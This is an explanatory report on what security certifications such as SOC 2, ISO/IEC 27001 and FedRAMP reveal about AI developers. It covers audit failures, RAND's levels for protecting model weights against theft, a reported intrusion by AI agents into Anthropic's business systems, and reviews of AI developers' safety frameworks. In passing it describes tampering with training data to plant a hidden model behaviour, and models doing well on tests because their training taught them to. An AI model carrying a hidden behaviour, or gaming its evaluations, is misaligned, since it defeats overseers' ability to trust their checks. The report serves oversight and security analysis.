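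Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common attacks, including those by people with little technical skill. A foreign intelligence service trying to copy an AI developer's model weights would have far more skill and patience, and a theft that went unnoticed would not lead to an insurance claim.

### HITRUST's published breach rates

HITRUST is an American company whose security certificates are common in healthcare. Outside assessors examine each client, but HITRUST reviews every assessment and issues every certificate itself, so it can count breaches among all the holders. Its *Trust Report 2026* (2026) says that 99.62% of certified environments reported no breach in 2025, up from 99.41% the year before. HITRUST deserves some credit for collecting this figure, since neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 has a central body that publishes a comparable one.

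HITRUST contrasts its 0.38% with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach. The comparison is unfair because HITRUST's figure covers only certified *environments*, the sets of systems included in a certificate, while the surveys asked about whole companies. If a thief stole data from an uncertified part of a certified company, HITRUST's figure would not include it. One of the surveys also found that 43% of British businesses had experienced a breach or an attack, so its figure may include attacks that failed.

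HITRUST would look bad if its breach rate were compared with the rate of insurance claims. Woods and Seymour cite an analysis of email systems by the insurer At-Bay, which found a claim frequency of only 0.12% across all organisations. The breach rate in certified environments is three times that. This comparison is just as misleading, because many breaches never lead to an insurance claim. The figures range from 0.12% to 43% mostly because people chose to count different things.

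HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Its contracts oblige certificate holders to report them, assessors ask about them at the one-year check on its most demanding certificate, and HITRUST monitors public sources. These methods will miss a breach that the holder never discovers. They may also miss one that the holder hides, and holders have an incentive to hide breaches.

One of HITRUST's checks uses a list that HITRUST does not control. American healthcare organisations must report large breaches to the government, and HITRUST says that none of the 50 biggest published in 2025 occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of the healthcare industry's exposed data sits in certified environments. If the share were 2% and certification made no difference, there would still be about a 36% chance of finding none in the top 50. If it were 5%, the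 chance would fall to about 8%, and the result would be fairly good evidence in HITRUST's favour. HITRUST could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of certified healthcare environments and the size of each.

### Whether the controls themselves work

Certifying security controls is useful only if the controls work. The best study cited here on whether they do is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues. It uses an official survey that 2,020 Israeli companies answered in 2020 and 2021. The companies reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the previous twelve months.

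In the raw data, companies with more security measures reported more attacks. This is more likely because companies buy security after an attack, or because they know they are attractive targets, than because the measures are harmful.

To separate cause from effect, the researchers used a security directive that the Israeli government published in 2017. Of the 993 companies that knew about it, 384 said they had implemented it fully. The researchers treated implementation as a source of differences in precautions that predated the attacks. In an *instrumental variable* regression, they used it to predict how many measures each company had, then related the predicted number to attacks, allowing for company size, industry and internet use.

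The relationship then reversed. For large, high-revenue companies that sold online and used cloud services, the researchers estimated that adopting six basic precautions cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six included strong passwords, prompt updates and two-factor authentication. For a similar group, going from 13 measures to 18 cut the chance from 81% to 58%.

These estimates are based on small differences. Companies that fully implemented the directive had 15.8 measures on average and the others had 14.7, while 42% of the first group and 49% of the second had handled an incident. The estimates treat the gap in incidents as the effect of roughly one extra measure. But a company that works through a government document of more than 140 pages may also install updates faster and train its staff better, and the estimates would wrongly count those benefits as effects of the number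 of measures. The incidents "handled" also included failed attacks. The exact percentages are unreliable, but the change of direction is good reason to distrust any simple comparison between certified and uncertified companies.

No outsider checked whether the Israeli companies had the measures they reported. Woods and Seymour's review also suggests that how a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk of compromise by 99% in a Microsoft study of individual accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh studied eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. One possible reason is that organisations don't use it on every account. Another is that Marsh may work with larger companies that face more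 skilled attackers.

This finding favours a Type 2 report over a Type 1 report or a questionnaire, because the auditor checks whether people actually used the control. But all three share a weakness. How quickly a company installs security updates was one of the strongest predictors of incidents in the review, and SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 largely let the company set its own deadline. An auditor could confirm that a company met a 90-day deadline every time even if attackers had 89 days to exploit a flaw.

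### When the worst applicants buy the certificate

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year but checked very little, relying mainly on the sites' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million of the most popular sites.

The data on trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. It entered a different email address in each site's registration form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated computers and scanned for spyware.

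| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Dishonest operators have more to gain from looking honest, so they will buy a seal if the certifier asks for little beyond a fee and a form.

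The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which can fail in more ways. The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members also rose from 0% of 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. That trend is less certain, because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by how they behaved later.

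TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. A more serious objection is that the seal concerned privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. A site could therefore keep every promise to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Visitors probably didn't know that, much as a customer may not know that a SOC 2 report leaves out the training cluster.

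The Better Business Bureau ran a rival seal, BBBOnLine, for which it examined applicants in more detail and required them to join a local bureau. Sites with this seal did better, but the evidence is weak. Three of the 287 were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate of 2.5%, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman also found in his regressions that the seal had no statistically significant advantage.

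BBBOnLine's strictness left it with a backlog of applications and only 631 certificates issued. It later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. A SOC 2 audit by a careful firm is harder for a bad applicant to pass than the review for either seal. A report of the kind Delve's accuser describes would be closer to TRUSTe's seal, and careless companies would have the most reason to buy it.

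### Gratis Internet, DigiNotar and Facebook

Individual failures can show which part of an audit went wrong. In 2004, after users complained, TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet, a company that offered free gifts online, and cleared it. Edelman recounts that the New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to. TRUSTe's certification covered privacy promises, so its scope was adequate, but the investigation failed to establish what Gratis did with its users' data.

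DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, the files a web browser uses to confirm that it has reached the genuine site. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates. Someone then used a false certificate for Google to spy on people's connections, and investigators counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt that September.

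DigiNotar had passed audits by the accounting firm PwC against a European standard for companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. When the security company Fox-IT investigated the later break-in, it found basic weaknesses. The servers it examined had no antivirus software, and the public web servers ran outdated programs. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was not strong.

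Scope may explain part of this failure, because the audit standard dealt with electronic signatures and the false Google certificate was an ordinary website certificate. But the servers for both kinds of certificate shared a domain. An auditor who had tried to move between parts of the network, even just to protect the systems in scope, would have had a good chance of finding the problem. Inadequate testing therefore looks like the larger fault. A reader of the audit certificate would reasonably have assumed that a company whose business depended on trust had at least separated its most sensitive servers.

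Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, reached in 2011 and finalised in 2012, Facebook had to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. PwC carried out the assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. During that period, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The data concerned up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the quiz, and the full story became public only in 2018.

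Facebook designed the privacy programme, chose PwC as the assessor and paid for the assessment. The outside developer had gathered most of the data before the assessment period began, so PwC could not have prevented the loss. But control over outside developers was central to the Commission's original complaint, and PwC's clean conclusion gave the Commission no warning that this control was weak.

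In 2019 the Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the settlement and rewrote the rules for the assessments. The assessor must now gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on assertions by Facebook's management. The Commission can also approve or remove the assessor. These changes suggest that the Commission blamed both the testing and the assessor's dependence on the company, which is consistent with the results of the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors.

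None of these cases shows that certification is useless. Suppose 10,000 companies hold a certificate and 0.5% of them have a serious breach each year, against 1% of comparable companies without one. Certificate holders would have half the risk but still suffer 50 serious breaches a year, enough for an embarrassing news story nearly every week. Break-ins prevented by measures such as quarterly access reviews would go unreported.

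The cases do show that a clean audit doesn't guarantee basic security. DigiNotar passed its audits with a weak password protecting its most important servers. A customer who spreads payroll data across many suppliers can tolerate an occasional failure like this, and may reasonably prefer certified suppliers if their average breach rate is lower. DigiNotar's customers depended on one company and could not undo the harm from a single break-in. Anyone in that position needs to know what the auditor tested on the most important systems, and cannot rely on a low average breach rate among certificate holders instead.

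## What the certificates held by AI developers cover

The most important systems for an auditor to test at an AI developer would be the machines that train new models and store their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of their certificates, but these lists are organised around the products that customers buy and don't include the training machines.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

These two developers are easy to compare because both mainly sell access to their own models.

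| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2, for the API and business versions of ChatGPT | Type 1 and Type 2, for commercial products |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes, for the API and business versions of ChatGPT | Yes, for commercial products |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for consumer and business "products and models" | Yes, for its AI management system |
| FedRAMP | Moderate, for government versions of ChatGPT and the API | High, for Claude for Government |
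| Auditor named on its web pages | None | Schellman, for ISO/IEC 42001 |

OpenAI gives the more detailed account. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated in July, is a table of products and the audits that cover them. It lists eight products for businesses, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. All three have ticks for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. The table does not list the consumer version of ChatGPT.

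OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The previous report covered January to June 2025, and the latest one starts the day after that period ended. This leaves no gap between them, unlike the gap that could leave Developer B's first months on a new storage cluster unexamined.

On another page, *Security & privacy*, OpenAI lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu as covered by its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but not Codex. One of the two pages may be out of date, and the certificate itself should show whether Codex is covered. OpenAI also states on this page that the Cloud Security Alliance's registry has "evaluated" its business products, but the badge below is labelled "Self-Assessment".

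Anthropic lists its certificates for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and deals with consumer products on a separate page. Customers can request the reports through a portal. Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry but gives no scope.

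Anthropic (2025) announced this certificate as "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI systems, with rigorous testing as one of the key elements. Anthropic also lists certification among its safety measures, straight after the tests it runs before releasing a model. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit supports the claim that Anthropic has such a framework and follows it, but not the claim that its tests would catch a dangerous model.

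### Training systems and unreleased models

OpenAI says an independent auditor evaluated "the infrastructure supporting" its API and business products. That should include the servers that run released models, which hold copies of those models' weights. A cluster that trains next year's model does not support any current product, so OpenAI could leave it out without contradicting its website. The public can't see the confidential system descriptions for OpenAI or Anthropic, so it can't tell whether either company left its training cluster out, as Developer A did, or included it, as Developer B did.

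OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the widest scope, since it covers models as well as products and refers to OpenAI's role as an "AI producer". The scope probably includes at least some model development. But the auditor gives no opinion on whether anyone could steal the weights. OpenAI lists an ISO Statement of Applicability among the documents on its trust portal, so a reader who obtains it can see which reference controls the company left out.

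FedRAMP is the most demanding entry in the table, at least for the systems it covers. Claude for Government meets the High baseline, and Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (July 2026) announced that two of the company's agent products were available in the same environment. OpenAI's government products are authorised at the Moderate level. But Anthropic tells its government customers that FedRAMP does not authorise models, because "AI models are software components, not cloud services". The authorisation applies to the environment a model runs in.

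Government customers can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, including an Amazon region for secret data. Copies of a model may therefore be stored in several places under different protections, and a thief needs only one copy. A copy in a FedRAMP High environment may be very hard to steal, but that helps little if a research cluster holds the same weights under looser rules.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of AI developers should cover more than the products the public can use. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a whole organisation by examining one part of it. Concluding from OpenAI's SOC 2 badge that its unreleased models are secure is an error of this kind.

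### Google, xAI, Alibaba and Meta

Google's certificates are harder to interpret because they cover so many services. Its cloud division has SOC 2 Type 2 reports and certificates under ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and in March 2025 Google announced FedRAMP High authorisation for the Gemini assistant in its office software. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so an audit of physical security at those sites may also provide some evidence about the security of its research systems. But audits of physical security and cloud services don't show which of Google's researchers can copy an unreleased Gemini model.

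xAI, the developer of Grok, has told business customers that it complies with SOC 2 Type 2, and offers details to those who sign a confidentiality agreement. In China, Alibaba sells access to its Qwen models through Alibaba Cloud, which has SOC 2 reports and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. As with Google, these cover a large cloud business of which AI models are one part.

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and Alibaba has done the same with many Qwen models. Theft is not a concern for weights that are already public, so a security audit for these models matters mainly for customers' data and for tampering. A business that runs Llama on its own servers relies on its own controls or its cloud provider's, not Meta's. The release of Llama's weights does not show which certificates Meta holds for the AI services it runs itself, or how well it guards models it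 has not published.

### What an attacker would want

An AI developer has at least four things worth attacking, and the usual certificates deal with them unevenly.

SOC 2 was designed to protect customer data, such as the contracts, program code and medical notes that businesses send to a developer.

*Model weights* are the product of very expensive training runs. Because the files are large, often hundreds of gigabytes or more, a developer can limit how much data leaves the systems that hold them, so that copying the weights takes a long time and sets off alarms. The Trust Services Criteria don't require any such limit.

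*Training methods* can be just as useful to a competitor and are much harder to contain. People discuss them in meetings, and an engineer could explain in a few sentences which change made a new model better, so limits on large transfers would not prevent a leak.

An attacker might also want the *ability to tamper*. Someone who could alter the training data or the weights might make a model behave normally except in circumstances they had chosen, and the developer would then deliver the altered model to its customers. SOC 2's common criteria help by requiring controls on changes to systems. Processing integrity, the SOC 2 category closest to this problem, is the only one of the five that OpenAI's report leaves out. Including it might not achieve much, because an auditor can check who approved a change to a model but would struggle to tell whether the model contains a hidden behaviour.

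### RAND's five security levels

The Trust Services Criteria don't specify which attackers a company should be able to resist. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

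The resources in the table are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation. The last column is a judgement about a company whose typical SOC 2 controls work and cover the systems holding its weights.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Resources | Typical SOC 2 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 | Usually enough |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Often enough |
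| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Some help |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Little help |
| 5 | The most capable agencies in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Almost none |

The usual controls work fairly well for levels 1 and 2. Attackers at these levels try stolen passwords and known flaws at many companies and move on when these fail. Two-factor authentication, prompt updates and closing old accounts remove most easy openings. However, a company that sets itself a slow deadline for urgent updates can get a clean report and still fall short of level 2.

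Level 3 is harder because it includes threats from insiders. Quarterly access reviews and manager approval reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, but they don't stop someone who still has access from misusing it. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running a programme to detect threats from staff. An auditor could test all of these if the company adopted them as controls, but a company could meet the criteria with much less.

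At levels 4 and 5, the attacker may buy or discover flaws nobody else knows about, recruit an employee, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the company. An auditor who checks that the company installs updates on time learns nothing about flaws that have no update. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take years and require help from government security agencies.

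FedRAMP High matches these upper levels more closely than SOC 2 does, because it prescribes hundreds of controls. But its baselines are set by how much harm a breach of government data would cause, whereas RAND's levels depend on who is attacking. A system can therefore meet every High control without its defences having been tested against a sustained attack by an intelligence service.

RAND measures attacks by the people, time and money behind them, and AI agents may be making those measures less informative. If agents can do several weeks of an expert's work overnight, a criminal with $10,000 could mount an attack that RAND would have placed at level 3. A developer that met level 2 in 2024 could then drop below it even if its security stayed the same. No one has published a revised scale showing how large this effect is, but the possibility is a good reason to treat RAND's dollar amounts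 as dated.

### What others have built on RAND's levels

Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in a February 2025 revision of its safety framework, which recommended a level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The framework recommended level 2 for models that could significantly help with serious cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. An auditor could then, in principle, check the company against these levels, though a recommendation binds a company less than a requirement does.

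Anthropic took a similar approach without simply adopting RAND's scale. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protection for its most capable models, with more than 100 security controls. These included a limit on the flow of data out of the systems that hold model weights and a requirement that a second person authorise certain kinds of access. Anthropic said the protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside government, but that it did not expect them to stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically. An outsider can learn more about the safety of the weights from this description than from a SOC 2 badge, but it is Anthropic's own account of its security.

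The SL5 Task Force, formed in 2025, has been working on what the highest level would require in practice. A developer would have to build much of the protection into its data centres and hardware from the start, so the work has to begin years before the protection is needed.

None of the certificates that OpenAI and Anthropic list refers to a RAND security level. A SOC 2+ report, which adds an outside framework to a SOC 2 audit, might be a way to cover one. The auditor could test whether the controls that RAND recommends for level 3 existed and worked all year. The auditor would also need people with a crime syndicate's skills to try to break in before concluding that the controls would stop such a group.

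### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents went through other companies' software that Anthropic uses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists the systems as sales, personnel and IT. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), a short news summary, adds that the agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and workplace messages on Slack.

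Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had reached some customers' contact and account details, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

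Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security, so breaching a well-known company is good advertising. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also connects Cathedral with DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic. Anthropic sells AI to businesses that care about security, so it benefits if the intrusion seems minor. Both companies agree that outsiders got in and reached internal business data. No independent investigator has published an account of how far the intruders could have gone.

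These systems were probably only partly within the scope of Anthropic's SOC 2 audit. Anthropic presents its certificates as covering commercial products, and Claude does not need the payroll system to answer a customer's question. However, an auditor would normally use the personnel system to get a list of departing employees, and the SOC 2 criteria require a company to supervise its suppliers. If Anthropic had promised customers to keep their account details confidential, the sales system might well have been in scope too.

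A clean report is compatible with the intrusion whether or not the affected systems were in scope. If they were out of scope, the auditor had no reason to look at them. If they were in scope, the auditor would have checked that Anthropic assessed its suppliers, installed updates and monitored for intruders. A flaw in a supplier's product that Anthropic could not have known about would not mean that any of these controls had failed, and the early detection would be evidence that the monitoring worked. If Anthropic knew about the flaw and missed its own deadline for dealing with it, that would be an exception, but one exception need not change the auditor's opinion.

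The next SOC 2 report may include more information. The AICPA's rules for system descriptions require a company to disclose incidents during the period that resulted from ineffective controls or caused a significant failure to meet its commitments to customers. Anthropic's customers can therefore check whether the report covering October 2026 mentions Cathedral. If it doesn't, they can ask whether Anthropic thought its controls had worked or had left those systems out of the report's scope.

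The intrusion is weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights. If the weights are on separate systems, as they should be, access to sales records does not give access to the weights. But details of who works on what and how much they earn could help a spy choose whom to approach. Business systems therefore matter for levels 3 and 4 even when no model is stored on them.

### The recording device at OpenAI

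On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend its meetings. People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

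凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, says Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison. Later that month a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes the defence as saying that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or, as some had speculated, working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume that their investigation was complete. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

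Whoever installed the device, OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report could not have covered the event, because the audit period ended on 30 June. If it had happened in May, the auditor might have checked who held badges for OpenAI's offices, under SOC 2's criterion on physical access to buildings and other sensitive locations. But the report concerns the API and business versions of ChatGPT, so the auditor would mostly have examined whether an intruder could reach customers' data. A room where executives discuss research plans matters much less to that question.

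The audit might also have looked at how OpenAI screens new staff. Alfozan joined in the first month of the audit period, so his file could have been among those the auditor sampled. The auditor would have checked whether OpenAI had carried out its usual background check, and a completed check would have been enough, regardless of what the employee did a year later. RAND puts insiders at level 3 because they have already passed the checks that keep strangers out.

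A clean report would also have been compatible with this event. OpenAI's controls may have worked quite well, since the company found the device within about two days and its cameras recorded who had been near the room. If OpenAI keeps to its yearly cycle, the next report will cover September 2026. If the scope stays the same, the auditor could test every control over customers' data without having a reason to enter that conference room.

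## Extending the audit from security to safety practices

Even a SOC 2 audit that covered every training cluster, copy of the weights and office at OpenAI would not show whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities as thoroughly as it has promised. Checking that would require an audit of its safety practices, which researchers have proposed doing with methods borrowed from security audits. These methods work fairly well for promises about procedure, but much less well for promises that depend on how dangerous a model is.

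### When the developer writes the criteria

In a SOC 2 audit, the AICPA writes the criteria and the company writes the controls. In an audit against a safety framework, the AI developer writes both the criteria and the controls. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reported that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025. These frameworks typically cover catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

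This arrangement favours developers that promise less. If Developer A promises to test its models "appropriately" and Developer B promises to run fourteen named tests before every release, only Developer B can clearly fail. A reader who sees a clean result for Developer A and two exceptions for Developer B may well trust the wrong company. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review from an *adequacy review*, which examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to limit the risk. SOC 2 has a similar weakness, but the AICPA's criteria at least set minimum requirements that the company did not write.

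Safety frameworks also call for more judgement than security controls do. An auditor can check a grant of access to model weights by looking for a ticket. A framework typically requires the developer to do something once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and experts with the same test results can disagree about whether it has. An accountant can confirm that the developer ran the tests and met to discuss them, but confirming that the developer reached the right conclusion takes someone who knows about as much as the people who made the decision.

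### Turning a promise into a control

Anthropic promised in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that outsiders who evaluate it should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor could check this promise. It is a public announcement and not a clause of Anthropic's safety framework, but it is recent, and the part about equity is precise. The table applies an auditor's method to that part, using an invented control.

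| Step | The equity rule |
|---|---|
| Promise | Evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic |
| Control | Staff open an evaluator's account only after she has signed a declaration that she owns no equity and the legal team has looked for her name in the share register |
| Evidence | The log of evaluators' accounts, the dated declarations and the share register |
| Test | Take every account in the log, find its declaration, compare the dates and search the register |
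| Possible exception | An evaluator's account opened on 3 March and she signed on 10 March |

As with grants of access to weights, the auditor starts from the log of accounts rather than the signed declarations. There would probably be few enough evaluators for the auditor to check them all, avoiding sampling error. A declaration signed a week late by someone with no shares is a minor exception, but if the register showed that an evaluator had owned shares throughout, the auditor would have to consider whether the control had worked at all.

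The test would miss shares that belong to the evaluator's husband or to a fund she has invested in, because they would not appear under her name. Anthropic would need to decide before the audit begins whether "equity" includes such shares, because a company that defines the term after the auditor has found them will be tempted to choose the definition that suits it.

The half about dependence is much harder to audit. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one partner, but the specialist unit that leads the work may depend more on the partnership. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether this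 counts as financial dependence. An auditor can only describe the relationship unless Anthropic sets a limit, for example that no evaluator may get more than 10% of its income from the company. The auditor could then report any breach as an exception.

Some promises are too vague for an auditor to test. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic complies whether it consults ten experts or none, so no evidence could produce an exception. Homewood and colleagues also quote Google DeepMind's statement that it expected its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially", which an auditor cannot test as a promise because it is a forecast.

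Homewood and colleagues propose replacing such wording with conditional commitments. A developer could write, for example, that if a model scores within 10% of a capability threshold, the company will obtain written opinions from two outside experts before releasing it. An auditor could then list the models that scored in that range and check that each had two opinions dated before its release. They also want reviewers to name the commitments that were too unclear to assess, which would put some pressure on companies to rewrite them.

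A developer can meet precise controls without keeping the promise they are meant to support. Homewood and colleagues describe a developer that wants its *safety case*, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, to stay accurate after release. Their five sample controls are two named monitors, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting users' feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer could confirm that all five were in place even though the safety case was wrong, because nobody at the company had anticipated how the model would fail.

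In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, raises a broader worry that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders have little to verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk, and a model may do well on behavioural tests because its training taught it to do well on them.

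Her objection is strong against an audit of whether a model poses very little risk, but weaker against an audit of whether a developer ran certain tests before release and acted on the results, which an auditor could check now. Readers might mistake the second kind of audit for the first.

### Compliance reviews, from minimal to comprehensive

Homewood and colleagues work through the practical choices in a compliance review, beginning with who should do it. They rate six kinds of firm. The "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) get high marks for compliance work, risk management, reputation and handling secrets, but a low mark for expertise in AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors each lack something too. The paper suggests pairing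 an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. METR is among its listed affiliations, so this could bring work to a contributor's employer, though it is hard to see who else could supply the missing expertise. The accounting firms' high mark for reputation also looks generous after PwC's clean audits of DigiNotar and Facebook.

The next choice is what the reviewer may see. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

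- *Structural* sources show how the company intends to govern itself. They include organisation charts and board minutes.
- *Procedural* sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice.
- *Operational* sources show what staff do from day to day. The reviewer interviews people, sits in on meetings and follows a piece of work from start to finish.
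- *Technical* sources include test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the models.

A reviewer with all four tiers can reach much firmer conclusions, but is also another person a spy could steal secrets from. Developers can limit this danger by making reviewers read documents in a supervised room, logging every file they open and splitting sensitive material among the reviewers.

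The reviewer can then judge compliance in three ways. The first, which takes the least work, is to grade each promise as written, but this leaves vague promises vague. The second is to turn the promises into controls and test a random selection under each objective, much as a SOC 2 auditor would. The third is to grade the maturity of each process on a scale. For example, a developer that has promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous would be at the bottom of a five-level scale if it made few or no forecasts, and at the third level if it made them consistently and managers used them. Homewood and colleagues think such scales probably go beyond a compliance review, which only has to determine whether the developer kept its promises.

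The company must also decide what to publish, whether a bad result will delay anything, and how often to repeat the review. If staff know that the review happens every March, they may follow safety practices more carefully that month. A review before each major release would encourage this extra care when it matters most, but the company would resist anything that might delay a launch.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages:

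| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | A few controls | Many controls |
| Public result | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
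| Effect of failure | No delay | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The minimalist package would be worth very little to outsiders. Accountants with no background in advanced AI would read organisation charts and board minutes and grade the company's promises as written, and the company could then announce that a review had happened. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is better evidence, because its auditor must at least test some records. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural sources give only limited assurance, and offer the minimalist package as a realistic first step. The middle package seems the least that a government or a customer should accept, because it includes reviewers who understand models, tests of some controls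 and publication of the result.

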